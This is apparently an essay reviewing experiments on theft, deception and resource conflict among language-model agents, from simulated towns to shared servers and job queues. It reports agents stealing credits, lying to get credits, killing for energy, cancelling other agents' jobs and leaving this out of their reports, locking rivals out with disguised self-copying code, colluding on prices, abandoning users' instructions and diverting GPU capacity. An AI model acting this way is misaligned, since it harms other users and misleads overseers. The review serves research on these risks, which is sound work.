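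Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each, and Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there. At that rate, an agent would have about a one in four chance of committing none in 1,826 actions, so Kade's records alone do not show that its behavior changed. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no violations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but no agent in that town burned down homes.

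Kade's thefts resemble the seizure of an outlaw's property in medieval Iceland more than ordinary robbery, because Kade was punishing an offender who had damaged a shared building as well as Kade's home. A count of violations does not distinguish these thefts from Flora's. If other agents had approved of Kade's thefts and condemned Flora's, that would have been evidence of a shared rule about when taking is allowed.

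These results come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had the same general outcome in each town, though the numbers varied. They were evaluating their own company's platform and chose cheap models over each developer's best. All four developers have since released newer models, so the differences between towns are weak evidence of how current agents would behave.

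### Credits obtained by lying

The Claude agents stole nothing, but they sent more confirmed false pleas for credits than the agents in any other town. An agent would tell several others that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down, and ask each for one, when the town's records showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search all the logged actions for deception, then checked its findings against the records. They confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

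The 18 messages came from far fewer separate decisions, because the researchers counted one plea sent to five agents as five deceptions. All 29 messages flagged in the Claude town, including 11 from openly declared experiments with false claims, came from about six episodes.

A holder who falls for such a plea gives up the credit voluntarily, so this is fraud rather than taking, though the effect on the holder is much the same. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but they class these pleas as breaking no explicit rule, and no tool description warned that a plea might be criminal. The Claude agents' restraint may therefore have depended partly on the word "steal", since an agent that respected others' claims to their credits should have been as reluctant to get them by lying as by stealing.

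The experiment also does not show how private defence would affect theft, because the 60 tools that agents used most include none for guarding credits. An agent could keep its credits from being stolen only by spending them on energy first.

### Two hungry agents and no rule

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The language-model agents use up energy as they act and die when it runs out. They can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack a neighbour, killing it and stealing its energy. The prompt describes these actions without forbidding any of them or telling the agents to survive.

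In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that told agents they were players in a simulation game. The table gives the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
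| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Their agents had no history together, nobody else was there to punish them, and a dead victim could not retaliate, so neither deterrence nor a norm developed by the pair explains this restraint well. It probably came from training, although an agent might also have failed to consider attacking. The three smaller or newer GPT models in the last row neither attacked nor shared under the standard prompt, so leaving another agent's energy alone did not require generosity.

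Training text may also explain the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb reasoning about survival from human writing, which is full of it. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," although nobody had told it that attacking called for an apology. The message resembles what a desperate character in a story might say, and it contains both a motive for taking and a sense that taking is wrong.

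The researchers interpret the drop in GPT-4o's attacks in the game version as a sign that its aggression reflects a real survival instinct. But since changing one sentence removed most of the aggression, it is hard to tell such an instinct from a response to the kind of story the prompt seems to begin. The drop itself is also uncertain. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time.

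Gemini models attacked in this test, which had no ban, and a later Gemini model committed the most crimes in Emergence World despite the ban there. Claude models attacked in neither simulation, apart from Kade's few offences. The comparison suggests that the choice of model may matter more than whether the designers state a rule, although the two simulations used different versions of the models and very different worlds.

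### A ruler built into the rules

In an earlier simulation, language-model agents seemed to go further and create their own government. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the paper was published, to test Hobbes's account of how people escape a state of war. Nine agents each started with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection from others.

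In the four baseline runs, all the agents eventually submitted to one ruler, in one case after 21 days. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robbery attempts fell from 39.1 to 3.7 percent of actions after the agents had a common ruler, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 percent. These results seem to strongly support Hobbes.

The prompts explain much of the early violence. They described agents as self-centred and not "restrained by any ethical considerations". They also stated that successful robbery would often bring more food and a higher social position, while farming would not raise an agent's position. If an agent had less than one unit of food, its prompt stated that its next action would be to rob. Scarcity was not the cause, because farming could produce more than enough food. An agent's harvest is its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so ten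 units of land produce five units of food on average, five times what an agent eats in a day.

The rules also made a single ruler likely. Concessions are permanent, and when a ruler concedes, its subordinates pass to the new ruler. Each concession by an independent agent therefore reduces the number of independent agents by one, and eight such concessions put all nine agents under one ruler. Agents were prompted to concede after losing many times to the same robber, so concessions were bound to accumulate as long as the fighting continued.

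Much of the peace that followed was also built into the simulation. Subordinates could not act against their ruler or resist it, which largely explains why resisted robberies fell from 31.2 to 1.0 percent of actions. The ruler could still rob them. With nine agents acting once a day, a ruler that robbed someone every third day would alone account for the remaining 3.7 percent of actions that were robberies. Farming may have increased because agents were safer, as Hobbes predicted, or because they had fewer other options.

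The prompts clearly draw on Hobbes, with references to "glory", violent death and a "commonwealth", and GPT-3.5's training data very probably included *Leviathan* or summaries of it. But some results did not follow directly from the prompts. When the researchers limited memory to a single day, agents took more than 90 days on average to reach a common ruler, and sometimes never did. Dai and colleagues call the dynamic "structurally Hobbesian" and do not claim to have reproduced Hobbes's psychology. To learn whether agents would choose a ruler, researchers would have to let subordinates leave, drop the instructions about robbing and conceding, and offer alternatives to a ruler, such as an agreement between equals.

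### Recalled or developed?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the agents in classic simulations had no background knowledge comparable to that of language-model agents. People in laboratory experiments also already know that stealing is wrong, but language-model agents may have read about the experiment or theory that a simulation is testing.

Agents that quickly turn to robbery and then submit to a ruler may therefore be recalling that pattern, as may agents that show restraint on the first day. Evidence that a group developed a pattern itself is stronger if behaviour changes during a run in a way that depends on earlier events in that run. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers also need to make agents' expectations observable and to remove, one at a time, the mechanisms that might shape them. In Emergence World, researchers could privately ask each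 agent, before it meets anyone and again every few days, whether it expects others to steal and whether it expects them to disapprove of stealing.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises the more basic objection that cooperation and norms matter only among agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group, and language-model agents have nothing at stake. When an agent in Emergence World dies, the model behind it is unchanged. The objection weakens any claim that these societies reproduce the origin of human norms. It matters less for predicting theft among software agents, since a victim loses its credits whether or not the thief has anything at stake. Researchers could also give success some consequence by copying only the richest agents' memories into the next generation.

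Because the models' weights stay fixed, agents can store what they learn as a group only in their memories or in shared records, such as a constitution. This allows a test that is impossible with people. Researchers could let a society run until theft became rare, then place the same agents in a new town with empty memories and no inherited laws. If the agents still left each other's credits alone on the first day, their restraint came from training or the prompt. If they stole as often as they did at first in the old town, they had probably learned restraint there from experience. Researchers could then move the old memories into agents driven by a different model to see whether the norm could be passed on.

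Researchers could remove enforcement in the same way. *PAVE* (2026), a review of experiments on rule-breaking by language-model agents, found none that examined compliance after researchers withdrew enforcement partway through a simulation. In one experiment it describes, agents could choose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated, while agents trained for step-by-step reasoning joined the one without it and exploited the others. Averaging results across models could hide such a difference.

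### A resource with no familiar rule

Another safeguard is to give agents a resource for which the usual respect for possession is sometimes a mistake. Suppose ten agents each start with one object of an invented kind. In a "settled" world, an object earns its holder one credit a day, except on days when it changes hands. In a "moving" world, an object earns one credit only on days when it changes hands, and the new holder gets the credit.

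If everyone leaves the objects where they are, the group earns ten credits a day in the settled world and none in the moving world. If every object changes hands each day, the group earns none in the settled world and ten in the moving world. Taking an object benefits the taker in both worlds. In the settled world, though, the taker's later income comes from the previous holder, and the group loses a credit each time an object changes hands.

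| What guides the agents | Settled world | Moving world |
|---|---|---|
| **A recalled rule against taking** | Leave objects alone | Leave objects alone |
| **Their own credits, without fear of retaliation** | Take | Take |
| **A rule suited to the group** | Leave objects alone | Take |

The researchers should not tell the agents when objects yield credits. Otherwise an agent could work out the best rule before meeting anyone, which would show good reasoning rather than a norm that developed in the group. If agents first left objects alone in both worlds and gradually started taking them only in the moving world, they would have replaced a familiar rule with one that suited their situation. To check that this was a norm and not a rule each of the ten agents had discovered separately, researchers could add a newcomer that had lived only in the other world, and see whether the residents objected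 to its behaviour and whether it adapted.

The actions also need neutral names. In Emergence World, agents could tell from the tool's name that they were stealing before they had read its description. Researchers could replace the name with an arbitrary code and describe only what the tool does, such as moving an object from one numbered slot to another. A separate copy of the model could then read the description and say what the action resembles. If it answered "theft", the description would not be neutral enough. Half the groups could use the same action under the name "steal", so that comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the word. Since one sentence about a game may have changed how often GPT-4o killed for energy, the experiment should also vary the surrounding story, with enough runs of each version to distinguish its effect from chance.

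## What happens when software agents compete for the same machine or queue?

In the simulated towns, agents could steal because the designers had given them a tool for it. Agents that write and run software can use ordinary commands to stop another agent's program or delete its files, if they share a computer and have permission to manage it.

Many agents already share computers. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured the use of high-performance computing systems, large machines that many people share. People who ran coding agents, which write and test software, made up 19.5 percent of users but submitted 55.8 percent of jobs, about five times as many per person as other users. They also used 42.7 percent of the time on GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Some of the difference may exist because people with heavy workloads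 are more likely to use agents.

### Stopping someone else's task

In June 2026, a user reported that an instance of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had cancelled GPU jobs belonging to sibling agents. This is one person's unverified account, so it is weak evidence about how agents usually behave. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts under controlled conditions.

In each of the 268 cases, a program was already doing useful work when an agent was asked to carry out another task that needed the same resource. The resources included memory, disk space and, in a few everyday cases, meeting rooms. The agent had the permissions needed to stop the first program, but no one had authorised it to do so, and it had no information about who the owner was.

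Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and ruined the existing one in 44.5 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 25.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 percent for Qwen3.8-Max. In one run, GPT-5.5 shut down a program that was using a GPU, started its own job there and reported only that its new job was running. In another, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to get the meeting room.

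Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5 percent of those runs, compared with 36.1 percent of the rest. Recognising a conflict clearly doesn't prevent interference, but it may not encourage it either, since an agent that intends to clear an obstacle must first identify it.

Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate of ruined tasks only to 38.2 percent. As in Emergence World, much of the taking continued despite a rule in the prompt. In 31.9 percent of the deliberate takeovers that succeeded, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor the agent's response to it. Victims who never learn why their work failed can't object or retaliate, which removes two of the ways a norm could take hold.

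Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Every case contains a conflict by design, and the existing program cannot defend itself or negotiate.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rivals could fight back. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine each (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in the programming language Python. One copy had to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The team ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

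The three instructions were incompatible, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work. Taking is hard to separate from defence here, because an agent that removed a rival's version was both protecting its own and seizing the server. None of the three had a better claim, because each was replacing a Python program on a user's instructions.

The agents had different instructions, but whichever model they ran, they quickly and wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own programs so that rivals would leave them alone. Some of the hostile code copied itself.

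One agent, running the model Mythos Preview, considered cutting off its rivals' access to the server. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. Hobbes gave a similar reason for striking first.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up and refused to escalate, and by truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

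| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6** | Most by force or without a settlement |
| **Opus 4.6** | Most by force or without a settlement |
| **Opus 4.8** | Most settled within two hours |
| **Mythos Preview** | Most settled within two hours, some by force at first and later by truce |
| **Mythos 5** | 98% by truce, in some cases after force; most within two hours |

Hyrax, a software company, read Anthropic's chart as showing force in 61 percent of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60 percent of Opus 4.6 episodes. These third-party figures are consistent with Anthropic's own description.

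The gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models is too large to be due to chance, given 120 episodes per model. Anthropic suspects the gap exists because the older models fail to consider what other agents are trying to do. Training in cooperation could also produce more truces, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Agents can have a high rate of truces even if they often fight first. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict. An agent that seizes the server, restores its rivals' access and then makes an agreement counts the same as one that negotiates from the start. To compare the models' effects on welfare, researchers would also have to measure the work agents destroyed and the time they spent fighting.

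### Whose welfare does a truce serve?

In many episodes that ended well, agents left notes in shared files or in the project's record of changes. They apologised, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly" by disguising a program.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language and agreed that the winner would keep the codebase. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

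Collective welfare has so far meant the sum of the agents' payoffs. That measure makes little sense here, because the agents were working for other people. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for without having a say.

Suppose a working backend is worth 10 to a user in the language they asked for, 4 in another language, and nothing while the agents keep breaking it. An endless fight gives the users a total of zero. If the Rust agent wins a tournament, the three users get 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. If it wins by force, they get 18 minus whatever the fight destroyed. The tournament therefore avoids the damage of a quick victory by force, but the same two users still don't get the language they asked for.

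The tournament can also produce the wrong winner. If the Go user's other software depends on Go, a Go version might be worth 20 to that user. Choosing Go would then give a total value of 28, ten more than Rust, even if Rust runs faster. A speed test would not reveal this to the agents, and the Rust agent has an incentive not to mention it.

Asking a human takes time, but it allows solutions that the agents have no authority to choose. Code can be copied without depriving anyone of it, so the users might decide to run three copies on separate machines. That would be worth 40 in the second example, before the cost of the extra machines. If all three users belong to one company that needs only one backend, a tournament may suit it well, but the company should still decide. So, as long as somebody answers, a truce in which all the agents stop and ask protects the users better than letting the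 agents settle the matter themselves.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats the fights as one of several dangers, where avoiding one can make another more likely. Agents that pursue their own task too eagerly may escalate a conflict, but agents that readily drop it for a group's goal are easier to draw into collusion. The losers of the tournament avoided escalation by showing some of the same readiness to give way that makes collusion easier.

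Agreements between agents can also harm people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit, and they avoided a price war at their customers' expense. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

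### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without attacking each other. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

It makes sense for each agent to ask more often if that improves its chances. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second and the system picks the next job at random from the requests, so each agent has a 10 percent chance of being picked. An agent that starts asking 30 times a second raises its chance to 30/39, or 77 percent. Once all ten do the same, each is back at 10 percent, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. At that rate, they would make 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours.

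This is the same kind of contest as the one over the harvest, except that the agents compete with requests instead of weapons. Unlike in the fight over the server, no agent has to lose for the group to do better. If every agent went back to one request a second, each would have the same chance of success as during the flood of requests, and the system would have less to process. The system could achieve this immediately by imposing a limit, but that would be a form of central enforcement.

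Copies of the same model may be particularly prone to such floods because agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice. They may all become hawks at once, unlike the mixed population in the hawk-dove game. Anthropic also saw this similarity in harmless choices. For example, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name.

The figure of 117 accepted jobs comes from a single run, and there is no count from a run without the flood for comparison. The system may have been unable to accept many more jobs even without the flood. The excess requests are obvious, but the number of jobs lost because of them is unknown.

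### Agents that negotiate for time

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a shared machine and a way to negotiate over it. The agents each had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. All testing took place on that machine, which only one agent could use at a time. In the standard setting, each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and a run lasted up to four tasks.

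Before each set of turns, agents stated which position they wanted, how long they needed and how many credits they would pay. They could then exchange private messages. Finally, each submitted a ballot with its preferred schedule, and software used the ballots to allocate the time. An agent's 25 minutes ran down while it waited for its turn, but not while it negotiated.

The researchers told the agents to decide mainly by price and gave them no other rule. They define an emergent institution as a rule, norm or commitment that agents devise themselves and that still affects who gets the resource in later rounds. For example, one agent proposed breaking ties in order of task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. This ordering is a convention, since the reverse order would have worked equally well.

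Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, the recorded sequences of what agents did and wrote. For the first task, the table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds in which language-model judges found each kind of behaviour.

| Model | Exchanged favours | Formed an alliance | Kept to an alliance at a cost | Protected a reputation | Made a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5** | 19 | 14 | 11 | 30 | 19 |
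| **Kimi K3** | 13 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 18 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 21 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Haiku 4.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four models at the top are recent and powerful. The others are older or smaller and relied more on familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Kumar and colleagues do not count that rule as an institution. However, it is hard to separate rules that agents devise from rules they recall, because breaking ties by number is also common in computing.

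An agent gives up nothing by talking about favours and reputation, so cases where agents did give something up are more informative. In one run, two GLM-5.3 agents each bid 350 credits to go first for four minutes. One let the other go ahead because of an earlier commitment about ties, and so had to wait four minutes, almost a sixth of the standard time for a task. Another agent wrote that it kept a promise because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

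In a run with GLM-5.2, the highest bidder let a rival go first because the rival needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare. The bidder cited a principle about protecting agents near their deadline, which it had followed two rounds earlier. It expected to finish its own turn with about 163 seconds left, so the sacrifice was small. These examples show that agents sometimes honour an agreement when breaking it would bring an immediate gain, but not that they would do so if honouring it meant failing.

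Agents formed these relationships only when they had memory. GLM-5.3 agents that could remember earlier rounds and tasks exchanged favours in 18 percent of rounds and formed alliances in 27 percent, while agents without this memory did neither. Kumar and colleagues infer that agents form alliances when they expect a long-term benefit. But agents without memory also forget their promises, so they cannot keep them even if they expect to benefit. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling agents with memory that the current task is their last.

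Many of the relationships did not last. Alliances became less common later in a run, and bids tended to rise. The median winning bid of GLM-5.3 agents rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. But in another comparison with equal budgets, their average bid fell over the tasks, so bidding wars were not inevitable. The design may have encouraged agents to abandon their alliances, because the reports they wrote after each task led them to discard strategies that had failed.

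Some alliances worked against other agents. GLM-5.2 agents favoured an ally over a rival with a similar claim in 6 percent of rounds. Huang and colleagues saw similar planning in an experiment in which three agents competed for GPU hours and could pay for priority. One agent planned to divide the last eight cheap hours between itself and a second agent, leaving none for the third. The third agent would have had to pay more or go without, although the plan would not have taken anything it already held.

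Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' institutions helped the group. The tasks were so hard that no agent completed the first one with any model, which means we can't use completion rates to judge the value of cooperation. An agent that keeps a promise may also be using its user's time on a deal the user never approved.

### Which differences matter?

The experiments differ in too many ways besides communication to show that agents fight when they cannot talk and cooperate when they can.

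| | Three agents and one server | Job queue | SCARCE | ClashBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do agents know about each other?** | Not at first | Unclear | Yes | They can find the other program, but not its owner |
| **Can they talk?** | Only through notes they think of leaving | No | Yes, privately | No |
| **Do they meet repeatedly?** | One long dispute | Repeated requests | Many rounds, up to four tasks | No |
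| **Can they divide the resource?** | Not under their instructions | Yes, by job | Yes, by time | In some cases |
| **Can they override each other?** | Yes | Only by crowding others out | No | Yes |

In SCARCE, the software prevented agents from running any command outside their allotted time. The agents negotiated over who would get the machine next, but they never had to decide whether to respect another agent's possession of it. Their agreements are therefore evidence about how agents divide a protected resource, but we can't infer from them whether the agents would leave an unprotected one alone.

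The server experiment and SCARCE differ in every row of the table, and Kumar and colleagues tested none of the models named above for the server experiment. Talk, repetition, divisibility and protection therefore vary together, and any of them could explain the difference in behaviour. Ahn and colleagues could attribute their human groups' gains to talk because the silent groups otherwise played the same game.

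Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between studies. The server experiment shows that different models behave differently in the same situation. SCARCE shows the effect of memory on GLM-5.3 agents, and ClashBench shows the effect of an instruction to leave other work alone. None of the three isolates the effect of communication.

In ClashBench, agents deliberately interfered in 84 percent of cases in which two programs needed the same exclusive name or address, but in only 27.3 percent of cases in which they could share a resource at reduced speed. When a divisible resource, such as disk space, had too little left for the new task, the rate was 51 percent. Agents may therefore interfere less when enough of a resource remains to share. They may also have less need to interfere when a task only runs slowly, since they can often still finish it.

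Another Anthropic experiment suggests that agents sometimes avoid conflict by dividing a resource on their own. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in one codebase, with a shared forum. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and went unused. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to files they had written. Sonnet 5 agents worked on each other's files and still got most changes accepted.

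The separate files resemble territories, though an agent may stay out of another's file only because editing it causes technical problems. Telling the agents that one of them was chief executive made little difference to the results. The commentary on the truces attributes this to the title's lack of power to cancel work or control budgets. It argues that an orchestrator with real control could have prevented the fight over the server by choosing one language before work began.

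To separate the effects, researchers could start with the server experiment and vary four features independently: whether agents know about each other, whether they can message each other, whether they will meet again, and whether the server can be divided among them. This gives 16 combinations. Running 20 episodes per combination, or 320 in total, would probably be enough to detect differences as large as the one between Mythos 5 and the older models. All the agents should be able to override each other, or they would again show restraint because the software protected the others' work.

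The researchers should record what each user receives as well as how the agents settle. After a truce, they could add a fourth agent that has a new instruction and doesn't know about the truce. If the others gave it a share of the server and explained their rule, the truce would have begun to work as a norm. If they joined to lock it out, they would have formed an alliance to defend what they held.

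## How could agents acquire defences for compute, data and tools?

The agents that fought over one server locked each other out, although Anthropic describes no training that taught them to. Software could acquire such defences in three ways. Selection can produce them if programs vary and those that keep the resources they need leave more copies. Reward can produce them if training strengthens defensive actions that led to a high score. A model that already knows how computers work can also improvise a defence while trying to finish a task. A developer who wants to prevent these defences has to know which process produces them, because a better reward may do little about a defence that an agent improvises.

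### Selection among programs

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. Ray began each run with one program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program measured its own length, reserved a space of that size, copied itself there and started again. Once the memory was 80 percent full, the system began to delete programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Random copying errors produced new variants. Nobody scored the programs, so a variant spread only if it left enough copies before the system deleted it.

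Parasites soon appeared. One flipped bit could make a program treat its middle as its end, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out the copying routine. The shortened offspring could still reproduce by running the copying routine of a nearby program. The neighbour lost nothing directly, but the parasite competed with it for memory and processor time, and had little more than half as much to copy.

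Then 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted these parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it soon died out, although it could live alongside the original program indefinitely. In some runs, resistant programs dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. But when Ray tested 15 parasites of 51 instructions against a resistant program, one survived.

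Another defence was to take over the parasite's processor. When a parasite ran the copying routine of what Ray called a hyper-parasite, the routine kept control and made the processor copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were close relatives, and some evolved to depend on their neighbours for part of the copying process. "Cheaters" of 27 instructions then appeared between them and exploited that dependence.

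Ray doubted that the code of real computers would support much evolution, because almost any random change breaks a program. Language models reduce this problem, since the changes they propose aren't random. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs may overwrite any part of a shared memory, including their rivals' instructions. A program can crash a rival by planting an instruction that stops whichever program runs it, and the last program still running wins.

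At each moment of a battle, the programs still running share a fixed number of points equally. If two programs both last to the end, each gets 1 point. If one crashes halfway, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. The researchers therefore selected programs that outlasted others, whether by protecting themselves or by attacking.

Programs that evolved against a single opponent were narrow specialists. The researchers evolved one against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie with 96.3 percent of the human programs, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9 percent. In a second experiment, each new program also had to face the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 such runs, later programs did better on average against human programs they had not met before, and one program beat or tied with 84.5 percent of them. Programs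 from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, though their code stayed different. This convergence was weak and detectable only when the researchers combined many runs.

The best programs usually ran many threads, or parallel strands of execution. A rival had to stop every thread to win, so running many of them is the nearest thing in the experiment to a pure defence. On an ordinary computer, an agent could get a similar benefit by starting several copies of a job. The experiment shows that such a defence can work against unfamiliar opponents in the same game, but not that it would protect other kinds of resource.

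Tierra and Core War are closed worlds, but a company could also select for defence without meaning to. Suppose it tries two versions of an agent on a crowded machine. The version that guards its jobs finishes 60 out of 100 jobs, and the other finishes 50. If these rates stay the same and the company assigns copies in proportion to finished jobs, the guarding version grows from 1 percent of copies to more than half in 26 rounds. This would happen even if the guarding version finished more jobs only by spoiling other teams' jobs, as long as the company didn't count those teams' losses.

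### Reward during training

The best-known example of learned defence comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which agents were trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The rewards did not directly depend on the boxes or ramps.

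| Games played | Who learned | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Early games** | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| **About 25 million** | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| **About 100 million** | Seekers | Use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| **About 110 million** | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| **About 380 million** | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter |
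| **Later** | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Each new strategy pushed the other team to find a counter. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but it continued with the ride on the box, which exploited a quirk in the simulated physics. Such a sequence isn't inevitable. When the researchers removed the walls and started every game with the same layout, the agents went through only two stages.

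The hiders learned what to lock and when, but they did not have to learn how to keep objects locked, because the software allowed only the team that had locked an object to unlock it. A program on a real computer has similar protection if the operating system enforces its access settings, but that protection is much weaker if its rivals also have administrator rights.

The agents' skills were also closely tied to the game. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks, and the trained agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three. Despite their long experience of building shelters, they learned another of the tasks, building a shelter around an object, slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, though they did as well in the end.

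In a variant of the game, the researchers rewarded one team for keeping food away from the other. They expected the defenders to build a large fort around the food, but the defenders used the preparation time to push the other team, which could not yet move, into a corner and trap it there with boxes. Since a reward for keeping something does not determine how an agent keeps it, an agent rewarded for finishing jobs on a shared machine could likewise learn to disable its rivals, even if the developer had expected it to make backups.

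*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper on the language-model agent ROME, reports that the agent diverted GPU capacity during its training to a use nobody had requested. This was taking rather than defence, because the agent was not protecting anything from a rival. The developers attribute the diversion to reinforcement learning, but the incident alone doesn't show whether the agent learned to do this from rewards or improvised.

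### Improvisation by a capable model

An agent that already knows system administration needs no training in defence. Suppose it has to keep a job running overnight. When the job stops, the agent reads the log and restarts it. If the job stops again, the agent writes a script to restart it automatically. If the log then shows that another account keeps stopping the job, the agent can block that account. Manuals and online forums explain each of these steps as routine maintenance, and a language model has probably read many such explanations, so it only has to treat the other account as one more obstacle to keeping the job running.

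Unlike a failing disk, another agent may react to a repair that blocks it. If its job also has to run, it will see the block as an obstacle and look for a way round it. The two agents can then get into an escalating fight although neither set out to harm the other, and each may believe that it is only fixing faults.

Improvisation is also much faster than the other two routes. Hiders played about 25 million games before they built shelters, whereas the agents in the server experiment devised their defences within a four-hour episode. But those agents ran on models that had already undergone extensive training. If that training rewarded persistence, it may have made them more likely to fight over the server, whether or not it involved a rival.

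To separate the effects of general knowledge and training with rewards, researchers could give the same job to one model before and after that training. A faulty timer would stop the job in some trials, a rival agent in others, and an administrator applying a published rule in the rest. If the model blocked the rival even before the training, its general knowledge would be enough to explain the defence. If it did so only afterwards, the rewards would have contributed. The trials with the administrator would show whether the model can tell an obstacle from a decision it should accept.

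### Holding on to compute

The kind of resource affects how an agent can defend it and who else suffers.

| Resource | What the holder can lose | Private defence | Who else it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Use of the processor | Keeping it while idle, automatic restarts, blocking rivals | Agents waiting for the processor |
| **Data** | Secrecy or income, but not the data itself | Hiding it or restricting access | People and agents with a harmless use for it |
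| **Tools and credentials** | Access | Cancelling others' access | Everyone else who relies on the tool |

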